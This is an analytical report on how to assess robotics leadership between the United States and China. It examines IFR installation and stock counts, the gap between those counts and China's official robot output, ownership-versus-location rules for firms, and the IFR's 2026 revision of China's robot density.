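# Robotics leadership between the United States and China: how to assess it from deployment data, statistics and industrial evidence

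## What "leading in robotics" can mean, and who produces the figures

Robotics is the design, manufacture and use of programmable machines that move or handle things with some autonomy. These machines range from welding arms in car plants to floor cleaners and two-legged humanoids. China and the United States are the two largest markets for factory robots, and officials, companies and analysts disagree about which of them leads the field. Robotics has also become a trade policy issue. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), a presidential proclamation of 28 October, concerns both finished robots and their parts.

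Claims of leadership in robotics often refer to different things. On Tesla's earnings call of 28 January 2026, Elon Musk, the head of the company, rated its humanoid robot, Optimus, above every Chinese humanoid then known, especially in AI, hand design and dexterity (Gasgoo, *Musk Says China Has Become the Biggest Competitor*). Tesla announced on the same call that it would convert car-making capacity to Optimus production (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 19 August, Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the American robotics trade body, told reporters in Beijing that "China is leading now". He cited a national strategy more than a decade old, strong manufacturing, a ready supply of components and large-scale deployment (Zhang, 2026, *China leading in global robotics race, but opportunities for China-US cooperation exist*). The interview appeared in the Global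 Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, but it also reports that Burnstein credited the United States with an advantage in AI and software. On 24 September, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade body that produces most robot counts, described China as "the world leader in robot adoption" in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

All three could be right, because Musk was talking about the best single machine, the IFR about machines in use, and Burnstein about a whole industry.

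### Five meanings of leadership

"Leading in robotics" can mean using the most robots, making the most, controlling the supply of parts, producing the best research, or having the most capable machines.

China's lead is clearest in the use of robots. Its factories took 59 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025, by the IFR's count. Chinese manufacturers supplied only 55 per cent of the robots installed in China, and foreign suppliers sold the rest. China's position as a maker is much stronger in humanoids. *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind*, published in July 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives Chinese companies nearly 90 per cent of 2025 humanoid sales and American companies less than 5 per cent. The same article places the leading robotics companies overall in Germany, Japan and Switzerland,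 so the Chinese lead it reports among humanoid makers does not extend to robot makers in general.

*Why it's nearly impossible to build a robot without China* (The Business Times, 2026) is about control of parts, which a country could have even if its own finished robots were mediocre. That control also has limits. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found that no country has a complete robotics supply chain and that Japanese and German firms are strong in several key components. It also found that China produces more research papers but US papers receive more citations on average, so both countries can claim to lead in research. Capability, the subject of Musk's claim, is the hardest of the five to check from outside, and Musk sells one of the robots he is comparing.

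People confuse the meanings of "leading" partly because they expect one kind of lead to produce the others. *The Deployment Gap*, Cheung's article for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, describes this process as a flywheel. Robots at work generate data about objects, forces and errors, which engineers use to improve the models and the hardware. Better robots are less risky for the next buyer, who orders more. In Cheung's view, leadership will therefore go to the country that deploys useful machines and learns from them fastest, however good its rival's best prototype is. Burnstein made much the same point in Beijing. VerWey describes a similar loop that starts with better AI models, which make robots more capable and so attract investment. That investment pays for production at scale, and the hardware then yields better data. China has the head start if the loop begins with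 deployment, but the United States may have it if the loop begins with models.

Neither loop is an established fact, and the deployment version would need robots that sense their surroundings. An ordinary factory arm repeats a set program. In VerWey's comparison of hardware, such an arm has position encoders in its joints, few other sensors and an optional camera, whereas a humanoid has depth cameras, force sensors and often touch sensors. The hundreds of thousands of new arms China installs each year therefore show that it uses robots on a huge scale, but they are much weaker evidence that it is gathering the data from which a general-purpose robot could learn.

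### Kinds of robot, and what the IFR leaves out

A total depends just as much on which kinds of robot it includes. The IFR keeps separate statistics for industrial and service robots. In March 2026 it was also collecting data from humanoid makers in a separate survey (IFR, 2026).

| Kind | What it is | Where the IFR puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | A jointed or sliding manipulator that welds, paints, assembles or handles goods | Industrial robots |
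| Collaborative robot ("cobot") | An arm that works alongside people, usually in a factory | Industrial robots, if it meets the same definition |
| Mobile warehouse robot | A wheeled machine that finds its own way and carries goods | Service robots; an arm mounted on it counts separately as an industrial robot |
| Service robot | A machine that does useful tasks for people or equipment, such as cleaning, milking or delivery | Service robots, consumer or professional according to whether the operator needs training |
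| Humanoid | A robot with a roughly human upper body | A separate survey |
| Quadruped | A four-legged, dog-like robot, often for inspection | Service robots, by the job it does |

The most quoted figures cover only industrial robots. *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's statistical yearbook (Müller, 2025), defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes, fixed or mobile, for use in industrial automation. "Automatically controlled" excludes an arm that a person steers with a joystick. "Reprogrammable" means that the user can change the motions without altering the mechanics, and "multipurpose" means that the machine can be adapted to a different application, with mechanical changes if necessary. The definition excludes much factory automation, including loaders driven by a machine tool's own controller,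 equipment that only assembles circuit boards, and automated storage systems. The IFR does count the handlers that move silicon wafers around a chip plant, because they have their own controllers.

The exclusions go further for robotics as a whole. VerWey repeats the IFR's list of things that are not robots: software, voice assistants, drones, autonomous cars, cash machines and smart washing machines. In the service-robot volume of *World Robotics*, the IFR assigns self-driving passenger vehicles to the car industry, which it does not represent, and omits military robots because it promotes peaceful uses. It also generally excludes drones, with exceptions mainly for fully autonomous ones. IFR totals therefore cannot support or refute a claim that a country leads in robotics if the claim is about driverless taxis or drones.

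Adding the industrial and service totals counts some robots twice. Müller explains that an industrial-type arm that mixes drinks or assists in surgery appears in both sets of statistics.

### Who counts, and with what interest

The IFR is an association of the industry it measures, and company executives run it. IFR's *Jane Heffner is New President of International Federation of Robotics* (2026) records the rotating presidency passing in July from an executive of Fanuc, the Japanese robot maker, to one from Teradyne Robotics, part of an American group. The vice president is from Stäubli of Switzerland. Müller, who directs the statistical department, says its purpose is to inform the robotics industry about itself. Member suppliers must report their figures, and other suppliers may. National associations fill gaps and provide a cross-check.

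The IFR promotes robots, so it benefits from news of growth. It has less obvious reason to favour China or the United States, and its members need an accurate picture of their own market. The coverage of China is a more concrete worry. Legal restrictions allow the Chinese association to pass on data only from its members, which could leave out some smaller Chinese makers, although Müller puts overall coverage at almost the entire market. Outsiders cannot easily check the figures, because the raw data stay with the department's staff and the IFR withholds any figure to which fewer than four companies contribute. IFR's *World Robotics 2026* costs €2,500 with access to the database, and the free press releases contain far less.

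China's National Bureau of Statistics counts the robots that larger manufacturers in China produce, regardless of who owns the plant or where the robots end up. Its figure can differ widely from an IFR figure for robot use without either being wrong. The bureau is part of a state that also sets goals for the industry. Cheung reports that Beijing wants the capacity to deploy tens of thousands of humanoids by the end of 2026. Such goals give firms and local officials a motive to report success, but this doesn't prove that the numbers are inflated.

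Customs agencies record the value and tariff code of robots and parts that cross a border. They have little stake in which country leads, and assessors can check their figures by comparing one country's recorded exports with its trading partner's recorded imports, which should roughly match. But tariff codes exist for levying duties, so a gearbox for a robot arm can share a code with gearboxes for quite different machines. Importers will also prefer whichever admissible code carries the lower duty.

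Where no official count exists, market research firms and investment banks provide estimates. They earn money by selling reports or from investors attracted by a growing market. Their definitions can be very loose. VerWey cites an estimate that roughly $100 billion has been invested in robotics since 2018, but judges it probably too high because it includes any deal with "exposure" to robotics. The estimate doesn't define "exposure", so it may have included driverless cars.

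Companies know their own numbers best, but they also have the strongest reasons to exaggerate them. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, announced in 2011 that it would install a million robots in its factories by 2014. VerWey notes that it had installed only 40,000 by 2016. In January 2025, Musk said Tesla planned to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and he was confident that several thousand would be doing useful things by the end of it. A year later, on the same call in which he ranked Optimus above its Chinese rivals, he said the robot was still in research and development and not in material use in Tesla's factories (Electrek, 2026). Plans therefore deserve the least weight. A sales figure in a stock-exchange filing, such as the one Cheung cites for the Chinese humanoid maker Unitree, deserves more, because a company can face legal penalties for false statements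 in it.

Few people collect robotics data, so many publications repeat the same figures. VerWey warns that robotics lacks robust datasets on supply, demand and use, and that the IFR and a handful of financial analysts therefore have disproportionate influence on the discussion. Two articles that agree may share a source. ITIF, for example, took its humanoid market shares from Visual Capitalist, a publisher of data graphics, so an article quoting ITIF and another quoting Visual Capitalist count as one piece of evidence. Readers can check for this by tracing each figure to whoever collected it and finding out what they counted. Even VerWey, after describing these problems, reports the companies' figures at face value.

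### A firm's location and its owner

A country's total also depends on whether the counter assigns firms to countries by headquarters or by owner. KUKA, which builds industrial robots, has its headquarters in Germany, but Midea, a Chinese appliance maker, owns it. VerWey lists KUKA with ABB, Fanuc and Yaskawa as the "Big Four", which together hold an estimated 75 per cent of the world market for industrial robots. KUKA is the only one of the four that counts as Chinese, and only when firms are assigned by owner.

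The same problem arises on the American side with Boston Dynamics, the maker of the Atlas humanoid, which still operates in the United States but belongs to South Korea's Hyundai. A ranking of humanoid makers by active patents, which VerWey takes from the data firm PitchBook, lists Boston Dynamics as American and places it second, behind China's UBTECH. If the ranking classified companies by owner, the United States would lose its strongest entry to South Korea.

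A manufacturer's nationality matters a great deal for market shares but not for counts of robots in use, since an arm working in Shanghai is part of China's total whoever built it. The share of the Chinese market held by "Chinese manufacturers" depends on whether KUKA is counted as Chinese. Components raise the same difficulty. VerWey cites a widely repeated figure that international firms supply 75 per cent of China's robot components, and points out that some of those firms, such as Japan's Nabtesco, have factories in China. It is unclear whether their local output counts as foreign or domestic.

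Which rule is better depends on the purpose. Location is the better guide to where the jobs and production skills are, and to which factories would still be running if trade stopped. Ownership is more useful for finding out who receives the profits and who decides where the next plant goes. An assessor can use either rule but must apply the same one to both countries. Counting KUKA as Chinese because of its owner and Boston Dynamics as American because of its location would inflate both countries' totals, since KUKA is based in Germany and Boston Dynamics has a South Korean owner.

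### Why Japan, Germany and South Korea belong in the comparison

The United States has more robots per manufacturing worker than China, but it is eighth in the IFR's June 2026 ranking, behind countries including South Korea, Germany and Japan. An American official could therefore truthfully say that the United States is more automated than China, and a listener could wrongly conclude that it leads the world.

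Japan, Germany and South Korea also supply much of what the United States and China use. Three of the Big Four have their headquarters in Japan or Germany. Even Global Times' *When the West is struggling with direction, China’s robotics takes another step* (2026), an editorial celebrating Chinese progress, credits Japan and South Korea with expertise in precision components. A falling American share of some market may therefore reflect Japanese or German gains as easily as Chinese ones, and only a table covering all five countries will show which.

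The United States looks far stronger in making robots and parts if an assessor counts Japanese, German and South Korean capacity alongside its own. Cheung urges Washington to build a secure supply chain with its allies for motors, reducers (the precision gearboxes in robot joints), sensors and batteries. Whether to count allied capacity depends on how far Washington could rely on the allies' firms in a dispute with China, where some of them have customers and factories.

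## Count the factory robots: yearly installations, robots in use and national output

The best data is on robot use, and the IFR collects nearly all of it. For each country it publishes yearly installations, meaning new robots put into use, and the operational stock, an estimate of the robots in use at year-end. China's National Bureau of Statistics instead counts robots produced. Its figure for 2025 is more than double the IFR's count of installations in China, so mixing the two sources can badly mislead an assessor.

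### How the IFR counts installations

The IFR gets its data from robot makers, not from the factories that use the robots. According to Jurkat, Klump and Schneider's *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (2022), each reporting company fills in two questionnaires, one listing its installations by country and application, such as welding or painting, and the other by country and customer industry. The IFR's statisticians check that the totals match and remove duplicates. They count only robots sold on the open market, so they leave out robots that manufacturers build for their own plants.

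A maker knows when a robot left its warehouse but often doesn't know where it ended up, because many robots go first to a dealer or to a system integrator, a company that builds robots into complete production lines. The IFR wants the date and place of the final installation but accepts shipments where makers have nothing better, which can put a robot in the wrong country or year. For example, if a Japanese maker ships an arm to an integrator in Michigan, which builds it into a welding line for a plant in Mexico, the arm may count as a US installation. If a dealer in Shanghai takes delivery of 500 arms in December and sells them in the spring, all 500 may count as installations for the earlier year. Müller describes both errors but doesn't estimate their size.

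### Installations in 2025

The IFR counted 354,000 robot installations in China in 2025, up 20 per cent from 2024 and 59 per cent of the world total. The United States came second with almost 38,500, up 12 per cent, and Japan third with 36,219. The United States rose to second place in large part because Japanese installations fell 19 per cent from about 44,700 in 2024, a level that would have kept Japan ahead.

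Factories worldwide installed 603,000 robots in the latest year, up from 254,000 in 2015, Popa reports in *China installs 59% of new factory robots as EU installations fall 11%* (2026), an article for the technology site The Next Web. Annual installations rose by about 60,000 from the year before, and China accounted for 59,000 of that increase.

American installations have stayed between 26,200 and 40,400 a year for a decade, according to *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025), from the American trade magazine Control Design. The 2024 figure of 34,200 was 30 per cent higher than that of ten years earlier. IFR's *Record 1.7 million Robots Working in China's Factories* (2024) reports that Chinese factories installed 276,288 robots in 2023. Chinese installations reached a record 295,000 in 2024 and a new record of 354,000 the following year.

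The breakdown by industry shows which industries account for the gap. The Chinese figures below come from Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), a state news agency's report of the IFR data. The exception is the food figure, which was calculated by reducing the 2024 total by the 37 per cent fall that Popa reported. The IFR published the American industry figures in June 2026 with a preliminary total of 38,000.

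| Industry | China, 2025 | United States, 2025 | Chinese installations per American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 96,400 | about 3,000 | 32 |
| Automotive | 78,900 | 13,500 | 6 |
| Metal and machinery | 78,700 | about 3,000 | 26 |
| Food and beverages | about 5,600 | about 3,000 | 2 |
| All industries | 354,000 | almost 38,500 | 9 |

China's lead is far greater in electronics than in cars, largely because so much of the world's electronics manufacturing is there. In 2024, Chinese plants installed 64 per cent of all the robots that electronics makers installed worldwide, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). A count of installations therefore reflects the size and type of a country's manufacturing as well as its readiness to automate. Robot density, which divides the number of robots in use by the number of manufacturing workers,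 corrects for size.

Small industries are a poor guide to trends. Chinese textile and clothing plants installed 5,700 robots in 2024, up 29 per cent, and the IFR presented this as a sign that robots were spreading into new fields. Popa notes that installations then fell by 92 per cent in 2025. A drop that large could come from one large project ending, or from suppliers classifying the same kind of robot under a different industry.

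### From installations to robots in use

The IFR estimates the number of robots in use by adding up the installations of the past 12 years, assuming that every robot works for exactly 12 years and is then retired immediately. The exception is Japan, whose robot association calculates its own figure.

The choice of 12 years matters more for some countries than for others. Suppose two countries each install 10,000 robots this year. The first has installed 10,000 every year for decades, while the second's installations have grown by 15 per cent a year.

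| Assumed service life | Stock with steady installations | Stock with 15 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50,000 | 38,500 |
| 8 years | 80,000 | 51,600 |
| 12 years | 120,000 | 62,300 |
| 15 years | 150,000 | 67,200 |

Raising the assumed service life from 12 to 15 years adds 25 per cent to the stock of the first country, where installations are steady. It adds only 8 per cent to the stock of the second, where installations are growing, because that country installed few robots 13 to 15 years ago. Shortening the service life also reduces the first country's stock by a larger percentage.

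The United States is much like the first country, and China like the second. The Japan Robot Association's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*, which reproduces IFR figures, lists 2,027,190 industrial robots in use in China at the end of 2024, 450,455 in Japan, 393,714 in the United States, 391,870 in South Korea and 278,881 in Germany. The world total was 4,663,698, and the IFR puts it at about 5 million a year later. Updating the Chinese and US figures by the same method gives roughly 2.3 million robots in China and a little over 400,000 in the United States at the end of 2025.

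The same series shows how many robots the IFR removes from its count. China had 1,755,132 robots at the end of 2023. Adding the 295,000 installed in 2024 gives 2,050,132, but the published stock for the end of that year is about 23,000 lower because the robots China installed in 2012 had reached the 12-year limit. The same calculation for the United States gives about 22,000. So the two countries installed almost the same number of robots in 2012, and by 2025 China was installing nine times as many. China's lead in stock, about five to one, is smaller than its lead in installations because the stock still includes robots from years when the gap in installations was smaller.

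Jurkat and colleagues express these write-offs as a yearly depreciation rate. If R is the stock at the end of a year, I the installations during it and δ the share of the previous stock that leaves service, then

R(this year) = (1 − δ) × R(last year) + I(this year).

Rearranging for δ gives 1.3 per cent for China in 2024 and 5.9 per cent for the United States. The American rate is higher because the American fleet is older; there is no reason to think its robots wear out four times as fast. A rule that removes robots only after twelve years removes very few from a young fleet like China's. Economists usually assume that some machines fail every year, and apply one constant rate to the whole stock. Jurkat and colleagues rebuilt the world stock in this way with rates of 5, 10 and 15 per cent, and found that 5 per cent came closest to the IFR's figures.

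There is little evidence on how long robots last. Müller cites a 2000 pilot study with major manufacturers that suggested an average closer to 15 years. Tax rules in Germany and the United States allow firms to write robots off in five or six years, but firms can refurbish a robot and keep using it long after that. Müller expects low-cost robots to last less than five years. If Chinese factories own more of these than American factories, the standard method overstates China's robot stock.

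Neither correction would change the ranking. With a service life of 14 years, the 2024 stock would include the robots installed in 2011 and 2012, which would add about 2 per cent to the Chinese total and 11 per cent to the American one. China would then have about 4.7 times as many robots as the United States, instead of 5.1 times. Going back further is difficult because the IFR's figures for the United States before 2011 include Canada and Mexico. China would still lead even if every robot it installed before 2021 were excluded. It had 956,477 robots at the end of 2020, according to JARA, and its stock grew by 1.07 million over the next four years. That increase alone is 2.7 times the entire American stock.

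### Who made the robots installed in China

Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rose from 30 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2024, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. It slipped to 55 per cent in 2025 because foreign suppliers' installations grew faster than Chinese suppliers'. Foreign suppliers' installations rose by 27 per cent to about 159,000, while Chinese suppliers' rose by 15 per cent to 195,000.

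Foreign suppliers must have won a larger share within some industries in 2025, because changes in which industries bought robots do not explain their overall gain. Car plants, where Chinese suppliers had 31 per cent of installations in 2024, installed 38 per cent more robots in 2025. Metal and machinery firms, where Chinese suppliers had 90 per cent of installations in 2024 according to the IFR, installed 44 per cent more. These two effects roughly cancel out. If Chinese suppliers had kept their 2024 share of each industry, they would again have had about 57 per cent of the whole market in 2025. The published figures do not show in which industries foreign suppliers gained.

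The one-year dip of two percentage points is small compared with the 27-point rise over the previous four years, but it counts against any forecast that simply extends that rise to 2030. The split between domestic and foreign robots is also based on the supplier, not the place of manufacture, so a "foreign" robot may have been made in China.

The American market looks quite different. Most robot hardware in the United States comes from Japan and Europe, as Control Design notes.

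### Why China's official output is so much higher

The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025* gives an output of 773,074 industrial robots for the year, more than the 603,000 that the IFR counted as installed worldwide. Output and installations are different measures, so dividing the first figure by the second would wrongly suggest that China makes 128 per cent of the world's robots. A less obvious version of this mistake is easy to make because news articles often print the two kinds of figure together. South China Morning Post's *Chinese factories keep robot roll-out despite global decline* gives around 290,000 installations in China for all of 2024, then an official output of nearly 370,000 for the first half of 2025. Both figures are correctly labelled, but a hurried reader could conclude that the market had more than doubled.

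Even comparisons within the official series need care. The bureau's monthly data give output of 556,369 for 2024, according to DBnomics' *Industrial Robots* (2025), a page on a site that republishes official statistics. An increase from that figure to 773,074 is 39 per cent, yet the bureau reports growth of 28 per cent. The bureau surveys industrial firms with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan. Firms enter and leave that group each year, so the bureau calculates growth for a group that is as consistent as possible. Growth of 28 per cent implies comparable 2024 output of about 604,000, so about 48,000 of the apparent increase comes from changes in coverage.

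Several factors could explain the gap between official output and IFR installations, and published data give rough estimates for some of them. The table starts with the bureau's 2025 total and subtracts the most robots that each factor could plausibly account for.

| Step | Robots | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Official output | 773,000 | 773,000 |
| All robots that the IFR counts as installed in China | 354,000 | 419,000 |
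| Exports, at $30,000 each | 58,000 | 361,000 |
| Robots left unsold at the makers | 28,000 | 333,000 |

Foreign-owned plants matter a great deal when comparing China's official output with the 195,000 robots from Chinese suppliers, because a robot that a Japanese company builds in China counts toward Chinese output, while the IFR credits it to a foreign supplier. These plants cannot explain a gap between official output and the full 354,000, which already includes foreign suppliers' robots. The table's assumption that all 354,000 were built in China is too generous, since China imported industrial robots worth $1.25 billion in the first eleven months of 2025, according to *中国工业机器人贸易月度监测报告* (2026), a trade monitor from UIBE Digital Economy Lab at a Beijing university.

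Exports explain only part of the gap of 419,000 robots. China exported robots worth $1.742 billion in 2025, up 52 per cent, according to MOFCOM's *出口商品技术指南* (2026), the commerce ministry's guide for exporters. Converting that value into a number of robots requires an average price. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* reports an IFR estimate of $16.7 billion for a year's installations worldwide, or roughly $30,000 a robot. Chinese exports may well be cheaper. At $10,000 each, they would come to 174,000 robots, and more than 200,000 would still be unexplained after all three steps. Exports alone would close the gap only if the average exported robot cost about $4,200, but VerWey puts the bottom of the price range for industrial robots at $20,000.

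Unsold stock can explain only a small part of the gap. Across all Chinese industry, sales in 2025 came to 96.4 per cent of the value of output. If the same ratio held for robot makers, about 28,000 of their robots went unsold, though the number could be higher because a fast-growing industry may build up stock in the hope of future orders. Robots in dealers' warehouses do not help to explain the gap, because the IFR accepts shipment figures and has often counted those robots already.

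That leaves about 333,000 robots unexplained, or more than 40 per cent of official output. The most likely explanation is that the bureau uses a broader definition of an industrial robot than the IFR. The bureau's release does not define the term, so its total may include machines that the IFR leaves out, such as machine-tool loaders and wheeled robots that carry goods around a plant. The total probably does not include household floor cleaners, since the bureau lists 18.6 million service robots separately.

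Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. The New York Times obtained unpublished IFR production data, and TechNode's *China installed nearly 300,000 industrial robots in 2024* (2025) repeats the main result, that China made a quarter of the world's industrial robots in 2023 and a third in 2024. World installations in 2024 were about 543,000. If world production was similar, China made about 180,000 robots by the IFR's definition, compared with 556,000 by the bureau's. Since both figures measure production, exports and dealers' stocks cannot account for the difference.

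The 180,000 figure is itself doubtful. Chinese suppliers installed about 168,000 robots at home that year, which would leave only 12,000 for their exports and the output of foreign-owned plants in China. The IFR may have assigned production to countries by the maker's nationality, or the "third" may be a loose rounding. TechNode's article also gives world totals that do not match the IFR's published ones. But even if the true figure were 250,000, the official count would be more than twice as high.

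The bureau may well also count robots that the IFR misses, such as those from some smaller Chinese makers and those that firms build for their own use, which could explain part of the gap. The published figures cannot be used to separate the effect of these omissions from that of the difference in definition.

The official series is still useful for spotting changes early because it comes out almost every month, whereas the IFR's final figures arrive about nine months after the year ends. Both rose in 2025, output by 28 per cent and installations by 20 per cent. Output in the first two months of 2026 was 143,608, up 31.1 per cent, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation from January to February 2026*. This is good evidence that Chinese production was still growing fast, but it cannot be used to calculate China's share of the world market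 because no other country's figure in the comparison uses the same definition.

### Cheap robots, expensive robots and robots that never arrived

All these counts treat every robot as equal. Industrial robots cost between $20,000 and $150,000, according to VerWey, so a factory that buys 75 of the cheapest spends the same as one that buys ten of the most expensive. The IFR's figures would still show 7.5 times as many installations at the first factory. They also ignore technical progress. As Jurkat and colleagues point out, a robot from 2019 is counted the same as one from 1993.

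Counting robots by value instead of units would correct part of this but create other problems. The IFR's market values leave out the software, computers and other equipment that a working system needs. The robot itself is only about a third of the system's cost, according to an IFR estimate cited by Jurkat and colleagues. The value data are also weaker for China, because the IFR had to estimate the value of its market when Jurkat and colleagues wrote in 2022, while national associations reported the value of the other major markets. Price is also a poor measure of usefulness, since an arm that costs half as much but makes the same weld is just as useful to the factory. Units are a better measure of how much work factories have handed to robots, provided the robots are of similar kinds, while value is more useful for judging which country's robot makers earn the most.

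Company announcements are a worse substitute for installation counts. By 2016, two years after its deadline, Foxconn had installed only 4 per cent of the million robots it had promised. An assessor could have seen the problem when Foxconn announced the plan in 2011 by comparing it with national figures. A million robots in three years meant installing more than 330,000 a year, when all the factories in China together were installing about 23,000. The IFR would not have counted robots Foxconn built for itself, but the company could hardly have built enough to make up the difference. China's entire stock of robots did not pass one million until 2021, and the country did not install 330,000 in a single year until 2025.

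Forecasts and early estimates need the same caution, even when they come from the IFR, which compiles the counts. In June 2026 it estimated that China had installed about ten times as many robots as the United States in 2025, but the ratio in the final figures was 9.2. Its September forecast of 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 includes robots that nobody had ordered by then.

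## Adjust for the size of the economy: robot density and its denominators

China has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States, but it also has far more factory workers. Robot density allows for this difference:

robot density = 10,000 × industrial robots in use ÷ people employed in manufacturing

The IFR's newest robot density figures, for 2025, are 193 for China and 323 for the United States, according to *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*, an article in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas about the IFR's November 2026 release. Two years earlier, the IFR had put China well ahead. The order reversed because the IFR changed its count of Chinese workers.

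### From third place to twenty-second

In November 2024, IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* ranked China third in the world, with 470 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023, and the United States tenth, with 295. Takayuki Ito, then the IFR's president, said in IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* that China had achieved its ranking despite "a huge manufacturing workforce of around 37 million people". Müller records that the following year's edition of *World Robotics* put China at 567 for 2024.

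In April 2026, the IFR published a 2024 robot density of 166 for China, which ranked 22nd, and 307 for the United States, which ranked eighth. The IFR attributed the Chinese figure to updated labour market data from China's National Bureau of Statistics and did not mention the earlier figure of 567. It also gave *World Robotics 2025* as its source, so people citing that yearbook may now give either number.

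The IFR had not changed its count of robots. Dividing the stock by the density shows how many workers each figure assumes:

- 2023, old figure: 1,755,132 robots ÷ 470 × 10,000 = 37.3 million workers
- 2024, old figure: 2,027,190 robots ÷ 567 × 10,000 = 35.8 million workers
- 2024, new figure: 2,027,190 robots ÷ 166 × 10,000 = 122 million workers

The world average for 2024 fell at the same time, from 177 to 132. That implies about 90 million more factory workers worldwide, and China accounts for 86 million of them. So almost all of the IFR's revision was to its count of China's workforce.

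### Which workers the old figure left out

Amelia Michael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a newsletter post from before the revision, also worked backwards from the IFR's figures and looked for a matching Chinese statistic. The closest was an official series for "urban non-private units", which put manufacturing employment in 2023 at about 35.8 million. This series leaves out rural companies and private ones, so the IFR's density included their robots but not their workers.

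Michael had no access to the IFR's paid methodology, so this was an inference, but the later figure of 567 supports it. Dividing the 2023 robot stock by the 2023 workforce count gives a density of 491, which is not what the IFR published for 2023. Dividing the 2024 robot stock by the same workforce count gives exactly 567. The IFR was probably using the latest count available, which was a year old.

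According to Michael, China's 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed manufacturing workers. Michael used the 105 million to calculate a robot density of 167 for 2023, and later added a note that the IFR's new figure of 166 was very similar. But the two figures are for different years. The table compares figures for matching years.

| Workers counted | Number | China's density, 2023 | China's density, 2024 |
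|---|---|---|---|
| Urban non-private units | 35.8 million | 491 | 567 |
| Census employees | 105 million | 167 | 193 |
| Census employees and self-employed | 123 million | 143 | 165 |
| IFR, before the revision | not published | 470 | 567 |
| IFR, after the revision | not published | about 142 | 166 |

The 142 in the last row comes from the IFR's report that China's density rose by 17 per cent in 2024. Michael's figure for 2023, 167, is 18 per cent higher than that, but nearly identical to the IFR's figure for 2024. The two match because the IFR's 2024 workforce and robot stock were both about 16 per cent larger than Michael's, the stock because a year had passed. Michael was right that the old figure was nearly three times too high. However, the IFR's revised figures fit the count that includes the self-employed much better, and the match does not show that the two calculations used the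 same workers.

Whether to count self-employed workers in China's figure depends partly on whether the American figure counts them. The IFR's US density of 307 implies 12.8 million workers. Michael found that the equivalent number for 2023 matches the US government's payroll survey, which excludes the self-employed. The like-for-like comparison for 2024 is therefore 193 for China against 307 for the United States, which reduces the American lead from 85 per cent to 59 per cent. Excluding the self-employed also gives a better measure of how automated factories are, since someone who makes furniture alone in a workshop is unlikely to buy an industrial robot.

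Neither choice puts China ahead. To match the American density in 2024, China would have needed a manufacturing workforce of only 66 million, which is 39 million below even the narrower census count. Assuming a longer service life would not narrow the gap either, because it raises the American stock by a larger percentage.

### Reading the figures for 2025

The density of 193 that the IFR published for 2025 equals the 2024 density calculated with 105 million workers, but this is another coincidence. China had roughly 2.3 million robots at the end of 2025, so a density of 193 implies about 120 million workers. The IFR is evidently still using the broader count. With 105 million workers, China's 2025 density would be about 220.

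China's density rose by 147 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), a Swedish electronics publication's report on the same release. That puts the 2020 figure at 78, which again implies about 122 million workers. The IFR has therefore applied the larger workforce to earlier years too, and nearly all of the rise comes from additional robots. The old series exaggerated growth as well as the level, at least in 2024, its last year. It showed a rise of 21 per cent, although the robot stock grew by less than 16 per cent, because the group of workers it covered was shrinking.

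Joining the old series to the new one gives meaningless results. China's robot density would appear to have fallen from 470 in 2023 to 193 in 2025, while the country was installing record numbers of robots. The regional averages have the same problem. The IFR published a density for Asia of 182 for 2023 and 131 for 2024, yet reported an increase of 11 per cent.

South Korea's figure, which fell from 1,220 in 2024 to 1,066 in 2025, may have changed for a similar reason. If the workforce had stayed the same, the country's stock would have had to shrink by about 49,000 robots in a year when it installed 30,000. South Korea would have had to retire some 79,000 robots, more than twice as many as it installs in a typical year. A new count of Korean workers is a much more likely explanation. South Korea still leads the world by a wide margin, and the apparent fall shouldn't count as evidence that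 its factories are removing robots.

### Dividing by output

The size of a manufacturing sector can be measured by value added as well as by number of workers. Value added is what factories earn from sales minus what they spend on materials and other inputs. In World Bank data for 2024, manufacturing value added is roughly $4.7 trillion in China and $2.9 trillion in the United States. Dividing the robot stocks by these amounts gives about 430 robots per billion dollars in China and about 135 in the United States.

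So the order reverses, and China leads by about three to one. Rounding in the dollar figures doesn't matter much, because the United States would lead only if Chinese value added were more than five times the American amount, or about $15 trillion. Converting yuan at market exchange rates probably undervalues Chinese output, but not by nearly that much.

China has more robots per dollar of manufacturing value, but the United States has more per worker because an American manufacturing worker produces five to six times as much value as a Chinese one at market exchange rates. Robots per worker equals robots per dollar multiplied by dollars per worker, and the American lead in dollars per worker is larger than the Chinese lead in robots per dollar. Robots are only one reason for high value per worker. Oil refineries and drug makers produce a lot of value with few robots, which lowers the American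 figure for robots per dollar.

Robots per worker is the right measure of how far robots have supplemented or replaced human labour. Robots per dollar of output is better for judging how heavily a country's production relies on them. A high ratio of robots to output can also mean that the robots are doing low-value work, so it isn't necessarily a good sign.

### Comparing one industry at a time

National density also depends on a country's mix of industries. Car plants use far more robots per worker than most factories, so a country with a large car industry will look more automated. Suppose that in two countries car makers have 1,500 robots per 10,000 workers and all other manufacturers have 150. If car makers employ 10 per cent of manufacturing workers in the first country and 4 per cent in the second, the national densities are 285 and 204. The first country appears 40 per cent more automated,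 although robot density is the same in both countries for car makers and for other manufacturers.

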